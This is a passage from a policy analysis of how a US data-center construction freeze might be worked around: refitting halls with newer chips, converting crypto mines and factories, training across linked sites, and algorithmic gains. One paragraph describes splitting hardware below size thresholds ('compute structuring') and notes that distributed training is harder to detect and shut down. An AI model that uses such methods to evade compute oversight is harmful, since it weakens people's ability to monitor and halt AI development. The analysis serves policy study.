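Most ordinary data centers weren't designed for these loads. According to SemiAnalysis, the market started with racks of at most 5 to 10 kilowatts, and IntuitionLabs says most traditional colocation halls, where several companies rent space, allow 10 to 12 kilowatts per rack. Such a hall can hold one H100 server per rack, but a 132-kilowatt GB200 rack would require new cooling and power distribution, and in many cases a new floor.

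Weight may be the hardest problem to fix. Slashdot's *Racks of AI Chips Are Too Damn Heavy*, summarizing a report in The Verge, puts coming AI racks at 5,000 pounds, compared with 400 to 600 pounds three decades ago. Chris Brown, chief technical officer of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, said most attempts to retrofit older buildings would mean "bulldozing the building and starting over from scratch". Bisnow found similar pessimism among industry leaders, even though developers are converting office parks and factories.

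After the AI boom began in 2023, Meta sent engineers into five of its conventional data centers in New Albany, Ohio, to replace racks of ordinary processors with AI chips, according to The Information. The site had valuable power rights, and the five buildings became part of a very large cluster. So a company with enough money and a good enough reason can refit general-purpose halls on a large scale, at least for chips less dense than today's, and a construction freeze would give more companies a reason to do so.

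Air-cooled halls that can't be given liquid cooling can still use Blackwell chips in smaller servers. Introl says that cooling doors rated for 50 kilowatts per rack are enough for the B200. These halls can't move on to Rubin, because even the eight-chip Rubin server requires liquid piped to the chips, according to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*.

Halls that already hold GB200s are much easier to refit because they have liquid cooling and strong floors, and Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack as a successor in the same series. The operator still has to deliver 227 kilowatts to a position that used to take 132, but will have fewer racks to supply. The gain is smaller, however, since Rubin gives about twice the GB200's computing power for the same electricity. Air-cooled H100 halls could get 3.5 times their current computing power, but they need the most construction work.

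Later refits may be even harder. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold* describes Nvidia's plan for a 600-kilowatt rack, Rubin Ultra, in 2027. Nvidia's current design for Vera Rubin halls allows for 198 to 330 kilowatts per rack, so an operator that had just refitted a hall to that design would need new power and cooling equipment before installing Rubin Ultra racks.

### Growth from replacement alone

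Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI give an idea of the yearly rate. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its power capacity for several years in a row.

| End of year | Power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | about 920 |

OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year and its computing power roughly quadrupled, so hardware efficiency grew by about a third a year (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33). If its electrical power had stayed the same, better hardware alone would have increased its computing power by roughly that much each year.

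This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1.33 mostly reflects the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumed. The figure is still consistent with the longer trend in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). From H100 to Rubin, 8-bit energy efficiency rises by a factor of 3.5 over about four years, or 37% a year.

The 16-bit gain over the same four years was only about 12% a year. Much of the recent improvement has come from making chips especially fast at low precision, and that can't continue for long. Going from 8 bits to 4 would give another large gain, but little further reduction is possible. A reasonable estimate is that replacing older chips will increase computing power by 30–40% a year for the next few years, though that rate may be too high for later years.

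Replacing every chip at once gives much more than 40% because it catches up on several years of improvement in one step. At the end of 2025, Blackwell chips provided most of OpenAI's computing power, but older chips were still running and pulled down the fleet's average. An operator who replaced the oldest quarter of a hall each year would get a similar long-run growth rate, with the average chip always a year or two behind the newest. Replacing the whole hall would bring it straight to the newest level, but there would be no further gain until better chips came out.

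Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e, would need roughly 30 gigawatts. The same power would run about 53 million H100e of Rubin chips, 2.6 times as much. Training compute has historically grown fivefold a year, so that gain would cover about seven months of growth. After that, with chips improving 40% a year, another fivefold gain would take nearly five years instead of one. The initial gain would be smaller starting from today's fleet, because chip makers have sold many Blackwell chips and new TPUs in 2026.

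### Would operators replace working chips?

Replacement could stay well below these figures because chip makers may not produce enough chips to replace the old ones as well as fill new buildings, and because the old chips are still worth a lot of money.

If 72% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 are in the United States, they need about 22 gigawatts of power. Using that power for Rubin chips instead would take the equivalent of around 38 million H100s, about as much computing power as chip makers worldwide have probably sold in 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, supplying those chips would take about five months of 2027's production. There is currently no sign of spare chips to fill such a large order.

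At about $4.50 per H100e-hour, the rate Google is paying SpaceX, the 50,000 old H100s in the example would earn nearly $2 billion a year. Few owners would willingly unplug them. It makes more sense to leave them running and put the new chips in a new building.

A freeze would rule out new buildings, so new chips meant for US halls would have to go into existing ones, go abroad if the law allowed it, or wait in a warehouse. Each H100 left in place would take up about two kilowatts that could support 3.5 times as much computing with newer chips. At the same price per H100e-hour, the refilled hall would earn almost $7 billion a year instead of $2 billion, leaving about $5 billion a year toward the cost of the refit and the chips. At the 2025 price of about $1.50, the difference would be about $1.6 billion, and whether to replace the chips would be a much closer decision. A shortage of computing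 power would raise rental prices, and chip makers with fewer places to sell to might have to lower chip prices, both of which would favor replacement.

How soon operators would replace older chips in existing halls depends on whether the freeze lets builders finish projects they have started. If it does, about 25 gigawatts of new US capacity could still open in 2027, and the newest chips would go there first. Operators would have little reason to remove working H100s until those new halls were full, so replacement would probably become important only in 2028, when the supply of new halls began to run out.

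## Turning crypto mines and factories into AI data centers

An AI company with no room left in its own data centers could convert cryptocurrency mines or disused factories, both of which have attracted a lot of interest. Mines usually have plenty of power, though few of their buildings are worth keeping. A factory offers a huge empty building but rarely has enough power. How useful either would be under a construction freeze depends largely on whether the law restricts buildings or power supply.

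### What a mine offers and what it lacks

Bitcoin miners run computers that guess at the solution to a numerical puzzle, and the first to solve it earns new coins. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains that miners now use chips designed only for this task, so a mine's computers aren't useful for training AI. An AI company wants the mine's land, substation and especially its working grid connection, because getting a new connection can take years.

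Little else at a mine is suitable for an AI data center. Miners often stack their machines in containers, according to EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) notes that mining computers can run in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions, while AI servers need better cooling and networking and a more reliable power supply. A mine may also lack fiber, water, or a tenant with good enough credit. Miners have had little reason to buy backup generators, because an hour-long outage only stops them from earning coins for that hour.

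Even a mine's grid connection may be less useful to an AI data center than its capacity in megawatts implies. In Texas, miners are major participants in a program that enlisted large users, totaling up to 1,530 megawatts, to cut their consumption when demand peaks. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) quotes Ethan Vera of the mining-services company Luxor as saying that mines can power down instantly and that the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do this. A grid operator that accepted a 300-megawatt mine because it could switch off in a heat wave might refuse the same load from a data center that runs around the clock.

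Land and power are also a small part of the cost. Core Scientific (2026), a mining company that is becoming a data-center landlord, reported paying about $233 million for land and power in Hunt County, Texas, which it expects to support about 430 megawatts, or roughly $540,000 per megawatt. Introl's price for preparing an air-cooled hall for GB200 racks was $5–10 million per megawatt, so land and power might make up 5–10% of their combined cost with hall preparation, excluding chips.

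### How much power US mines draw

The last official count of US crypto mines dates from early 2024, when the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, identified 137 of them. The 101 mines for which it found a maximum load totaled 10,275 megawatts. Assuming they ran at 80% of that, they drew about 8,200 megawatts on average. EIA had planned a mandatory survey to get better figures but withdrew it in March 2024 during a legal dispute with mining companies. By April 2026 it had not tried again, according to the Congressional Research Service.

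A newer estimate has to start from the hashrate, which is the number of guesses the network makes each second. Philpot puts the US hashrate in the third quarter of 2026 at about 345 exahashes (345×10^18 guesses) a second, or 36.7% of the world total. The energy per guess follows from preliminary Cambridge figures in The Energy Mag. They put the whole network's consumption in December 2025 at an annual rate of 190 terawatt-hours, or about 21.7 gigawatts. The network's hashrate peaked that month at about 1,066 exahashes a second, so a trillion guesses took about 20 joules. If US miners are about as efficient as the rest:

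345×10^6 trillion guesses a second × 20 joules ≈ 7×10^9 watts

That is 7 gigawatts. The hashrate has risen since the summer, and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) put it near 1,100 exahashes per second in late October. If the US share hasn't changed, US mines now draw about 8 gigawatts.

The result is sensitive to the efficiency figure. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* estimated 28.2 joules per trillion guesses in June 2024. Using that figure would raise the summer estimate to nearly 10 gigawatts. The Department of Energy's range for 2024 was 25 to 100 terawatt-hours, or an average of about 3 to 11 gigawatts.

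### How much AI companies have already claimed

Former Bitcoin miners have signed more than 20 AI deals covering about 7.5 gigawatts, according to an estimate by the research firm Bernstein in Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026). Although that is about as much power as US mines use, the deals haven't used up all the mining power, because many are for power that never supplied a mine. Applied Digital, which holds the most contracted revenue, mostly builds new AI halls. The estimate of 7 or 8 gigawatts for US mining also excludes mines that have already converted, because they no longer contribute to the hashrate.

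*Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026) reports that miners had built and switched on roughly a quarter of the capacity they had leased out by August. If the same share applies to Bernstein's total, about 5.6 gigawatts was still unbuilt. About 2 gigawatts of mining power remains for new deals if all those contracts replace mines running today, and the full 7 or 8 gigawatts remains if none do. A reasonable guess is 4 to 5 gigawatts, but that is only the middle of a wide range.

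Dividing 4.5 gigawatts by 1.4 to account for cooling and losses leaves about 3.2 gigawatts for the computers, roughly an eighth of the 25 gigawatts that builders have started for 2027. With GB200 chips, the converted mines would hold about 3.9 million H100e, more than twice OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. With Vera Rubin chips, they would hold about 7.9 million at 8-bit precision. SemiAnalysis's forecasts probably already include many of the contracted sites, so counting them again here would overstate how much conversion could add.

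This room will shrink if Congress is slow to pass a freeze. Chowdhary (2026), in *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*, reports that Core Scientific and IREN, another large miner, aim to finish leaving Bitcoin mining by December 31. The wider industry is moving more slowly. Only about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's worldwide survey had used any of their power for AI, though more than 40% of the others said they were definitely exploring it.

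### Why miners convert, and how long it takes

By mid-2026, Bitcoin's price had fallen by about half from its October 2025 high, and miners were earning a little over $30 a day for each petahash (10^15 guesses) per second. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, a megawatt powers about 50 petahashes per second, which brings in roughly $580,000 a year. Electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $440,000, leaving $140,000 for wages, repairs and new machines.

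At the end of September, Core Scientific was billing AI tenants for 485 megawatts, which brings in $700 million a year, or about $1.4 million per megawatt. The tenants also reimburse it for electricity. AI hosting pays so much more than mining that miners have reason to convert their sites even without a freeze. A freeze could raise AI rents further, but a strong recovery in Bitcoin would make some owners hold out for more.

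Core Scientific's main tenant is CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, under a contract for about 590 megawatts. Core Scientific was billing for 243 megawatts when it published its first-quarter 2026 results and for 437 megawatts by mid-July. It expects the last 100 megawatts to start earning revenue within months. Core Scientific (2026) also announced 15-year agreements, backed by the chip maker AMD, for about 530 megawatts at five sites. The first of that capacity is due in the first half of 2027.

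Conversion has been slow. In its fourth-quarter 2025 results, Core Scientific restated its accounts from the second quarter of 2024 onward to reflect mining assets it had decided to demolish. If it made the first of those decisions in that quarter, it has taken more than two years to bring 485 megawatts into service. That is no faster than building a new gigawatt site, though work on some of Core Scientific's halls started later than on others. The main advantage of a mine is that its owner can start work without waiting for a grid connection.

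The accounts also allow a rough cost estimate. Core Scientific paid $824 million for property and equipment in 2024 and 2025 and had energized about 350 megawatts for CoreWeave by March 2026, or $2.4 million per megawatt. If the $447 million rise in its accrued expenses during 2025 was all unpaid construction bills, adding it would raise the figure to $3.6 million. Both figures include spending on unfinished halls, which overstates the cost of a finished megawatt, but they may omit equipment CoreWeave bought itself, which would understate it.

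TeraWulf, another miner, overcame the credit problem with Google's backing. In August 2025 it announced a $3.7 billion lease of a data center in western New York to the cloud company Fluidstack, according to Fortune (2025). Google agreed to backstop $1.8 billion of the deal and received an 8% stake in TeraWulf. Google has since helped arrange a deal with Cipher Mining too. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of TeraWulf's New York campus, Lake Mariner, so at least one frontier developer already relies on a former miner's site.

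IREN sells computing as a cloud service. In its latest quarter, AI cloud revenue nearly tripled to about $200 million, while mining revenue fell 58% to $28 million.

### The appliance factory in Memphis

In 2024 xAI, now SpaceXAI, wanted a very large training cluster quickly. Builders quoted 18 to 24 months, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, so the company looked for an existing building and found a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. The cluster, Colossus 1, came online over the Labor Day weekend. Elon Musk wrote that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Michigan Public, 2024). xAI then doubled the cluster to around 200,000 chips in about 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Other builders, including Oracle and OpenAI, took around 15 months to build large training clusters, according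 to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

The factory gave xAI a roof, a large floor and 15 megawatts of power. With as many chips per megawatt as the 100-megawatt hall in the refit example, 15 megawatts would run about 7,500 H100s, but the first phase had 100,000. The local utility expected the site to need 150 megawatts at full capacity, ten times the factory's original supply, and the site later grew to about 300 megawatts.

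Temporary gas turbines supplied much of the rest. Aerial photographs from the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35 turbines at the site. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) then announced on May 1 that a new substation was delivering 150 megawatts from the grid. xAI had installed batteries that could supply another 150 megawatts during outages and demand peaks. About half of the operating turbines were to keep running until a second substation opened, which the chamber expected that fall.

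Judging roughly from these dates, the project would have taken about a year instead of four months without turbines, because the first phase would have had to wait for the substation. That is still six to twelve months faster than the quotes for a new data center, so the building saved about as much time as the turbines did. A developer with the same factory but no turbines would have had to leave most of its chips unused until the following spring.

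xAI expanded in the same way. By early 2026 it had three reused buildings with 2.6 million square feet of space and 770,000 chips, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The buildings were old, but a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant supplied the power.

### Would a freeze stop conversions?

Converting a mine counts as construction in any ordinary sense of the word, because it involves tearing out a hall's old fittings and installing new power and cooling. Core Scientific's restatement is good evidence of this. The company had been carrying at full value assets it was about to demolish "in connection with the conversion of certain facilities", and its corrected accounts show $123 million of impairments for 2024.

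A strict freeze such as the federal bill would probably block converting a Bitcoin mine or an empty factory into an AI data center. The bill counts equipment as part of a data center, so installing AI equipment in an existing building would amount to building a new data center. A miner might argue that the ban on upgrading AI data centers doesn't apply to a Bitcoin mine, but this argument is weak because the site would be an AI data center once the work was done.

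A large mine with water-cooled machines already meets the bill's equipment test, so its owner couldn't upgrade it even to mine more Bitcoin.

A freeze on new starts would exempt conversions that had already begun. CoreWeave's last 100 megawatts could continue, and the AMD sites due first probably could too. The four leases miners signed in the six weeks before Bizouati-Kennedy's August article are at greater risk. They are worth about $44 billion, and none will bring in revenue before 2027. Demolition is quick and cheap compared with the rest of a conversion, so a miner who expected a freeze could demolish a few sheds and claim to have started. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting a conversion as started only once the new halls have foundations or installed cooling equipment.

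Conversions would be most likely to go ahead under a permit freeze. A working mine already has its land-use approvals and grid connection, and according to DLA Piper, New York's A11560 would exempt modifications of existing approvals. The most likely obstacle is backup power, because generators usually need air permits, which both New York's executive order and the Texas pause can delay. The Texas pause on new grid connections would make an existing mine more valuable, provided the grid operator let its owner replace mining, which can be switched off, with AI computing, which can't.

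A factory would be less useful than a mine under a freeze that also covered new power supply. If xAI had been unable to get turbines or a new substation, it could have run about 7,500 chips in the Electrolux building.

### Are these sites too small for frontier training?

The crypto mines for which EIA had load data averaged about 100 megawatts, and the sites in the AMD agreements average slightly more. That is less than a tenth of the power at New Carlisle, which suggests that such sites could run models for customers but couldn't train a frontier model.

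A 100-megawatt site full of GB200s has the computing power of about 86,000 H100s. Running for 100 days at 35% utilization, it would perform about 2.6×10^26 operations. That is half the estimate for Grok 4 and well above the 10^26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. So a single average crypto mine could apparently train a model of that class once it had the right building and chips.

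Several converted sites are much larger than average. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described the 300-megawatt Colossus 1 as still the largest fully operational single cluster in September 2025, not counting Google's training across several data centers. Epoch AI expects Lake Mariner to have about two-thirds of the computing power by March 2027 that New Carlisle had last June. In Rockdale, Texas, two mines share the site of a former aluminum smelter, and their operators told the state that each mine could need up to 500 megawatts. Together the mines would come close to New Carlisle's power, although they have separate operators.

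The objection is much stronger for record-size runs. A run on 2.5 million H100e, the size Epoch AI projected for late 2027, would need about 1.4 gigawatts at a site using Rubin chips, or 2.9 gigawatts with GB200s. No US mine is known to have that much power today. Core Scientific plans 1.5-gigawatt expansions at both Muskogee, Oklahoma, and Pecos, Texas, but a strict freeze would forbid them, and a freeze on new starts would block any part the company hadn't begun.

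Small sites can still help with large runs indirectly. A developer can move its customers' requests or its smaller experiments to a converted mine and use the freed capacity at its main campus for training. An average mine, with 86,000 H100e, could free about an eighth of New Carlisle's capacity this way.

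## Training one model across several sites

Small sites could contribute more directly to a large run if a developer could join them to train a single model. Joining sites would also raise the limit that a construction freeze puts on the size of a run, from what the largest existing campus can support to what all the developer's sites can support together.

Much of the world's AI hardware is outside the biggest campuses. Epoch AI estimates that the 86 sites in its data-center database hold about 44% of global AI compute. The table below shows the largest training run that different sets of hardware could complete in 100 days at 35% utilization. The Fairwater row adds Epoch AI's current estimate for Atlanta (769,000 H100e) to its projection for Wisconsin by February 2027 (890,000 H100e).

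| Hardware given to the run | H100e | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, at its projected size for November 2026 | 1.0 million | 3.0×10^27 |
| Colossus 2, the largest single site | 1.5 million | 4.5×10^27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin together | 1.7 million | 5.0×10^27 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet, at the low end of forecasts for December 2026 | 5 million | 1.5×10^28 |

If OpenAI trained across its whole fleet instead of at Abilene alone, its largest run would use five times as much compute, which is about a year of growth at the historical rate. The actual gain would be smaller because OpenAI also uses the rest of the fleet to serve customers and run experiments. If a frontier model needs only 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI could train one at Abilene in three or four days, so joining sites would matter mainly to developers without a large campus.

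### What the sites have to exchange

The usual way to join sites is data-parallel training, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model. At every step, the developer divides a batch of training text among the sites, and each site calculates a gradient from its share. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable values), that shows how to change them to reduce the model's error. The sites average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and start on the next batch. Because the copies stay identical, the result is the same as training on one campus with the same batches.

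Suppose the model has one trillion parameters and each number in the gradient takes two bytes. Each site must then send two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, after every step. The time this takes depends on the link. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated 1,000 kilometers of standard fiber and found that one wavelength of light could carry 52 billion gradient numbers a second. A pair of fibers can carry many wavelengths at once, and a standard arrangement is 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each. The cloud company WhiteFiber sells a bigger link, joining two data centers 83 kilometers apart at 136 terabits per second, according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026).

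| Link | Bandwidth | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| One wavelength over 1,000 km | 0.83 terabits per second | 19 seconds |
| One fiber pair with 64 channels | 51 terabits per second | 0.3 seconds |
| WhiteFiber's link | 136 terabits per second | 0.12 seconds |

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a distance of 1,000 kilometers adds a delay of only 5 milliseconds each way. That is negligible compared with the transfer times on all but the fastest links. If each training step takes 5 seconds of computing, using one fiber pair would slow training by about 6%, even if the chips sat idle while waiting for data. With a single wavelength, they would be idle almost 80% of the time.

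Distance is a much bigger problem for other ways of dividing the work, such as splitting one matrix multiplication among several chips, because the chips have to communicate many times within each step. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta dealt with this when it trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Meta used data parallelism between buildings and kept the methods that need the most communication within one zone of a building. Only 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings.

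Data parallelism may suit some newer models less well. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so it has more gradients to exchange for the same amount of computing. Li and colleagues found that as the number of experts grows, putting different layers of the model in different buildings becomes the better approach.

### From two sites to 23

NVIDIA tested data-parallel training of a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. Training ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips. Each site combined its own gradients first, so that less data had to cross the long link, and sent them in pieces while the chips kept computing.

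This is good evidence that distance itself isn't a barrier, but 3,072 chips is a small cluster. A larger cluster finishes each step sooner but still has to exchange gradients of the same size, so the exchange takes up a larger share of the time unless the developer uses bigger batches or a faster link.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger, hypothetical case in which a developer builds 23 data centers in the eastern United States and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The data centers are near gas power plants that each have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and perform 5×10^28 operations in 100 days, about 100 times the estimated amount used to train Grok 4.

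The main assumptions are:

- The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the developer trains it on 2,000 trillion tokens (word fragments).
- Chips achieve 30% utilization.
- Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each.
- Each link carries 6,000 terabits per second, so an exchange takes about 0.22 seconds and adds at most 5% to the training time.

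The batch size is the least certain of these. Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller runs to estimate the size beyond which larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each step of the imagined run would last only 0.27 seconds, and the exchange between sites would make training take about 80% longer unless the chips could keep computing during the exchange.

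The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost around $90 billion and the chips another $150 billion. Epoch AI's list of costs doesn't include the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. At 800 gigabits per channel, the design would need about 345,000 of them. If they cost $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion, still less than 1% of the total.

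A freeze would rule out this exact plan, which starts with 23 new data centers, but the same kind of network could connect existing ones. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because a network has more points of failure, is harder to engineer and needs permits in several states. Under a freeze, a developer that had outgrown its largest campus could not build a larger one.

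### Exchanging updates less often

Sites can train for many steps between exchanges. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model, then sends only the total change in its parameters since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, use the average to update a shared model, and continue from there. Douillard's team found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

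In the trillion-parameter example, 500 steps of 5 seconds take about 42 minutes. Sending two terabytes over the business internet connection takes 27 minutes, so the connection would be fast enough if training continued during the transfer. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, allows this. It also sends the model in pieces and uses 4 bits per number instead of 16, which would cut the transfer to about 7 minutes.

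The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. Epoch AI calculates that dividing a DiLoCo run among eight groups of chips reduces performance as much as losing a third of the training compute would. If this penalty kept growing at the same rate, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single campus to reach the same result.

Google improved on earlier results in April 2026 with Decoupled DiLoCo, in which the sites no longer wait for one another. A central program merges whichever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

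*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) compares the quality of the models. The table gives average benchmark scores for models trained with eight separate groups of chips.

| Model and test | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, text | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| 5 billion parameters, images | 58.7 | 58.8 |
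| Mixture of experts, text | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| Mixture of experts, images | 54.9 | 55.1 |

These differences are small enough to be noise. But averages like these can hide a modest loss of efficiency, and the models are tiny by frontier standards. Training 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 3×10^22 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times less than a 10^26 FLOP run. The loss may well stay small at frontier scale, and Douillard and colleagues say the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. However, no published result comes close to that size.

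The team mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run without hurting the model, so during a freeze a developer could add old hardware at other sites. They also let extra chips join a run part of the time, to imitate computers that are free at night. Quadrupling the number of chips for part of the run cut training time by 38%. A developer could do the same with the chips that serve its customers when demand is low.

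### What developers already do

Google has trained models across multiple sites since its first Gemini model. *Multicluster training* quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that model was "trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Google hasn't disclosed how far apart the sites were, but some of its campuses are close together. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes a group with sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and one more in Lincoln, Nebraska, 50 miles away. The firm expected the group to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

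Microsoft has linked sites that are much farther apart. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles from each other, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company spread the work because of the availability of land and power, and that it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some of it repurposed. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud division, said training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also connects to older AI supercomputers. Neither Microsoft announcement names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across both Fairwater sites, so they are better evidence of what the network can carry than of how developers use it.

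Building such a network can cost far more than Epoch AI's figure of $410 million. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth over $10 billion. However, Microsoft's network reaches many more places than one training run would need, and it serves many other purposes.

Developers still train some models at a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 3 as one of these and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model trained at many sites. Meta plans to train models across sites farther apart than neighboring buildings. Li and colleagues expect its next models to need millions of chips in regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart, and have tested the necessary software with spools of fiber up to 500 kilometers long.

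### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the chip time. A site that generates attempts needs a recent copy of the model but doesn't have to communicate with the other generating sites.

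The results are also small. A billion tokens of attempts come to about 4 gigabytes of text, 500 times less than the gradients in the trillion-parameter example. Each generating site needs a new two-terabyte copy of the model from time to time, but it can keep working with a copy a few steps out of date. Even a very small site could take part, because a single rack in Microsoft's Fairwater design has over 14 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model.

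The startup Prime Intellect has tried this over the internet. Epoch AI reports that the startup's INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 separate machines or clusters to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, and that generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. At that ratio, a developer could do five times as much reinforcement learning without enlarging its main campus if it generated all the attempts elsewhere.

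### What linking would need under a freeze

Training one model across existing sites requires no new power, since the chips are already running. If the developer uses a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, it may not need new fiber either, because many data centers already have connections of a few gigabits per second. Even a strict freeze therefore probably wouldn't stop developers from training this way. Synchronizing the sites at every training step would need more equipment. The federal bill doesn't clearly cover a cable between two distant sites, but new switches inside a data hall might count as an upgrade.

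Ownership could be a harder problem than distance. OpenAI rents from several cloud companies, which would have to connect their networks and agree to free up chips at the same time. Anthropic uses chips from four makers, while Google's published test mixed only two generations of its own chips. Developers could therefore approach the whole-fleet figure but probably not reach it.

Linking sites also makes it possible to avoid laws that apply only to data centers above a certain size. With Vera Rubin chips, a 19-megawatt building could hold about 33,000 H100e, so 30 such buildings would provide about a million H100e while each stayed below a 20-megawatt threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls splitting hardware to stay under a threshold "compute structuring" and warns that spreading training out also makes it harder to detect and shut down.

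The 30 buildings would still need 570 megawatts in total, along with land, fiber and local permits at each site. Finding that power may be easier than for one large campus. Epoch AI notes that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. One study found that the US grid has 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for data centers that cut their power use for 22 hours a year.

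A law based only on the size of each site, like New York's 20-megawatt bill or its 50-megawatt executive order, would probably allow training one model across the 30 linked buildings. The federal bill probably wouldn't, because its use test has no size threshold and a court might count the buildings as one data center.

Thousands of volunteers with ordinary internet connections are a much weaker substitute. The largest models trained this way by the end of 2025 had used about one-thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. The compute used in these projects was growing about 20-fold a year, and Epoch AI calculated that they would take five and a half years to catch up if both they and the frontier kept growing at recent rates. It doubts that they could gather enough hardware to catch up this decade.

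## More capability from the same training compute

Better algorithms produce a stronger model from the same training compute, whereas linking sites and refitting existing data centers increase the compute available. A freeze could therefore succeed in holding training compute flat for years while AI systems kept improving. How much it slowed that improvement would depend on how fast algorithms improve when compute is fixed, and nobody has published a measurement of that at frontier scale.

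"Algorithms" here includes the design of the neural network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, the choice and cleaning of training text, and reinforcement learning methods.

### One capability at two rates of progress

Suppose training a model that can do a particular job takes 10^26 FLOP today. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer will need a third as much compute next year and a ninth as much the year after. If it grows sixfold every year, the fractions are a sixth and a thirty-sixth.

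| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP for the same capability, threefold gains | 10^26 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 |
| FLOP for the same capability, sixfold gains | 10^26 | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |
| Effective compute of a 10^26 run, threefold gains | 10^26 | 3×10^26 | 9×10^26 |
| Effective compute of a 10^26 run, sixfold gains | 10^26 | 6×10^26 | 3.6×10^27 |

A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilization takes about 33,000 H100-equivalent chips. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year for two years, reaching the same capability in the same time would take about 900 chips, which would run on less than 2 megawatts. So a freeze couldn't keep today's capabilities out of reach of smaller developers for long.

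The effective compute of a fixed run matters more for the frontier. Without a freeze, training compute also grows about fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 15-fold to 30-fold. With training compute held flat, it would grow only threefold to sixfold. Capability scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so the fair comparison is between logarithms:

ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41 and ln 6 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.53

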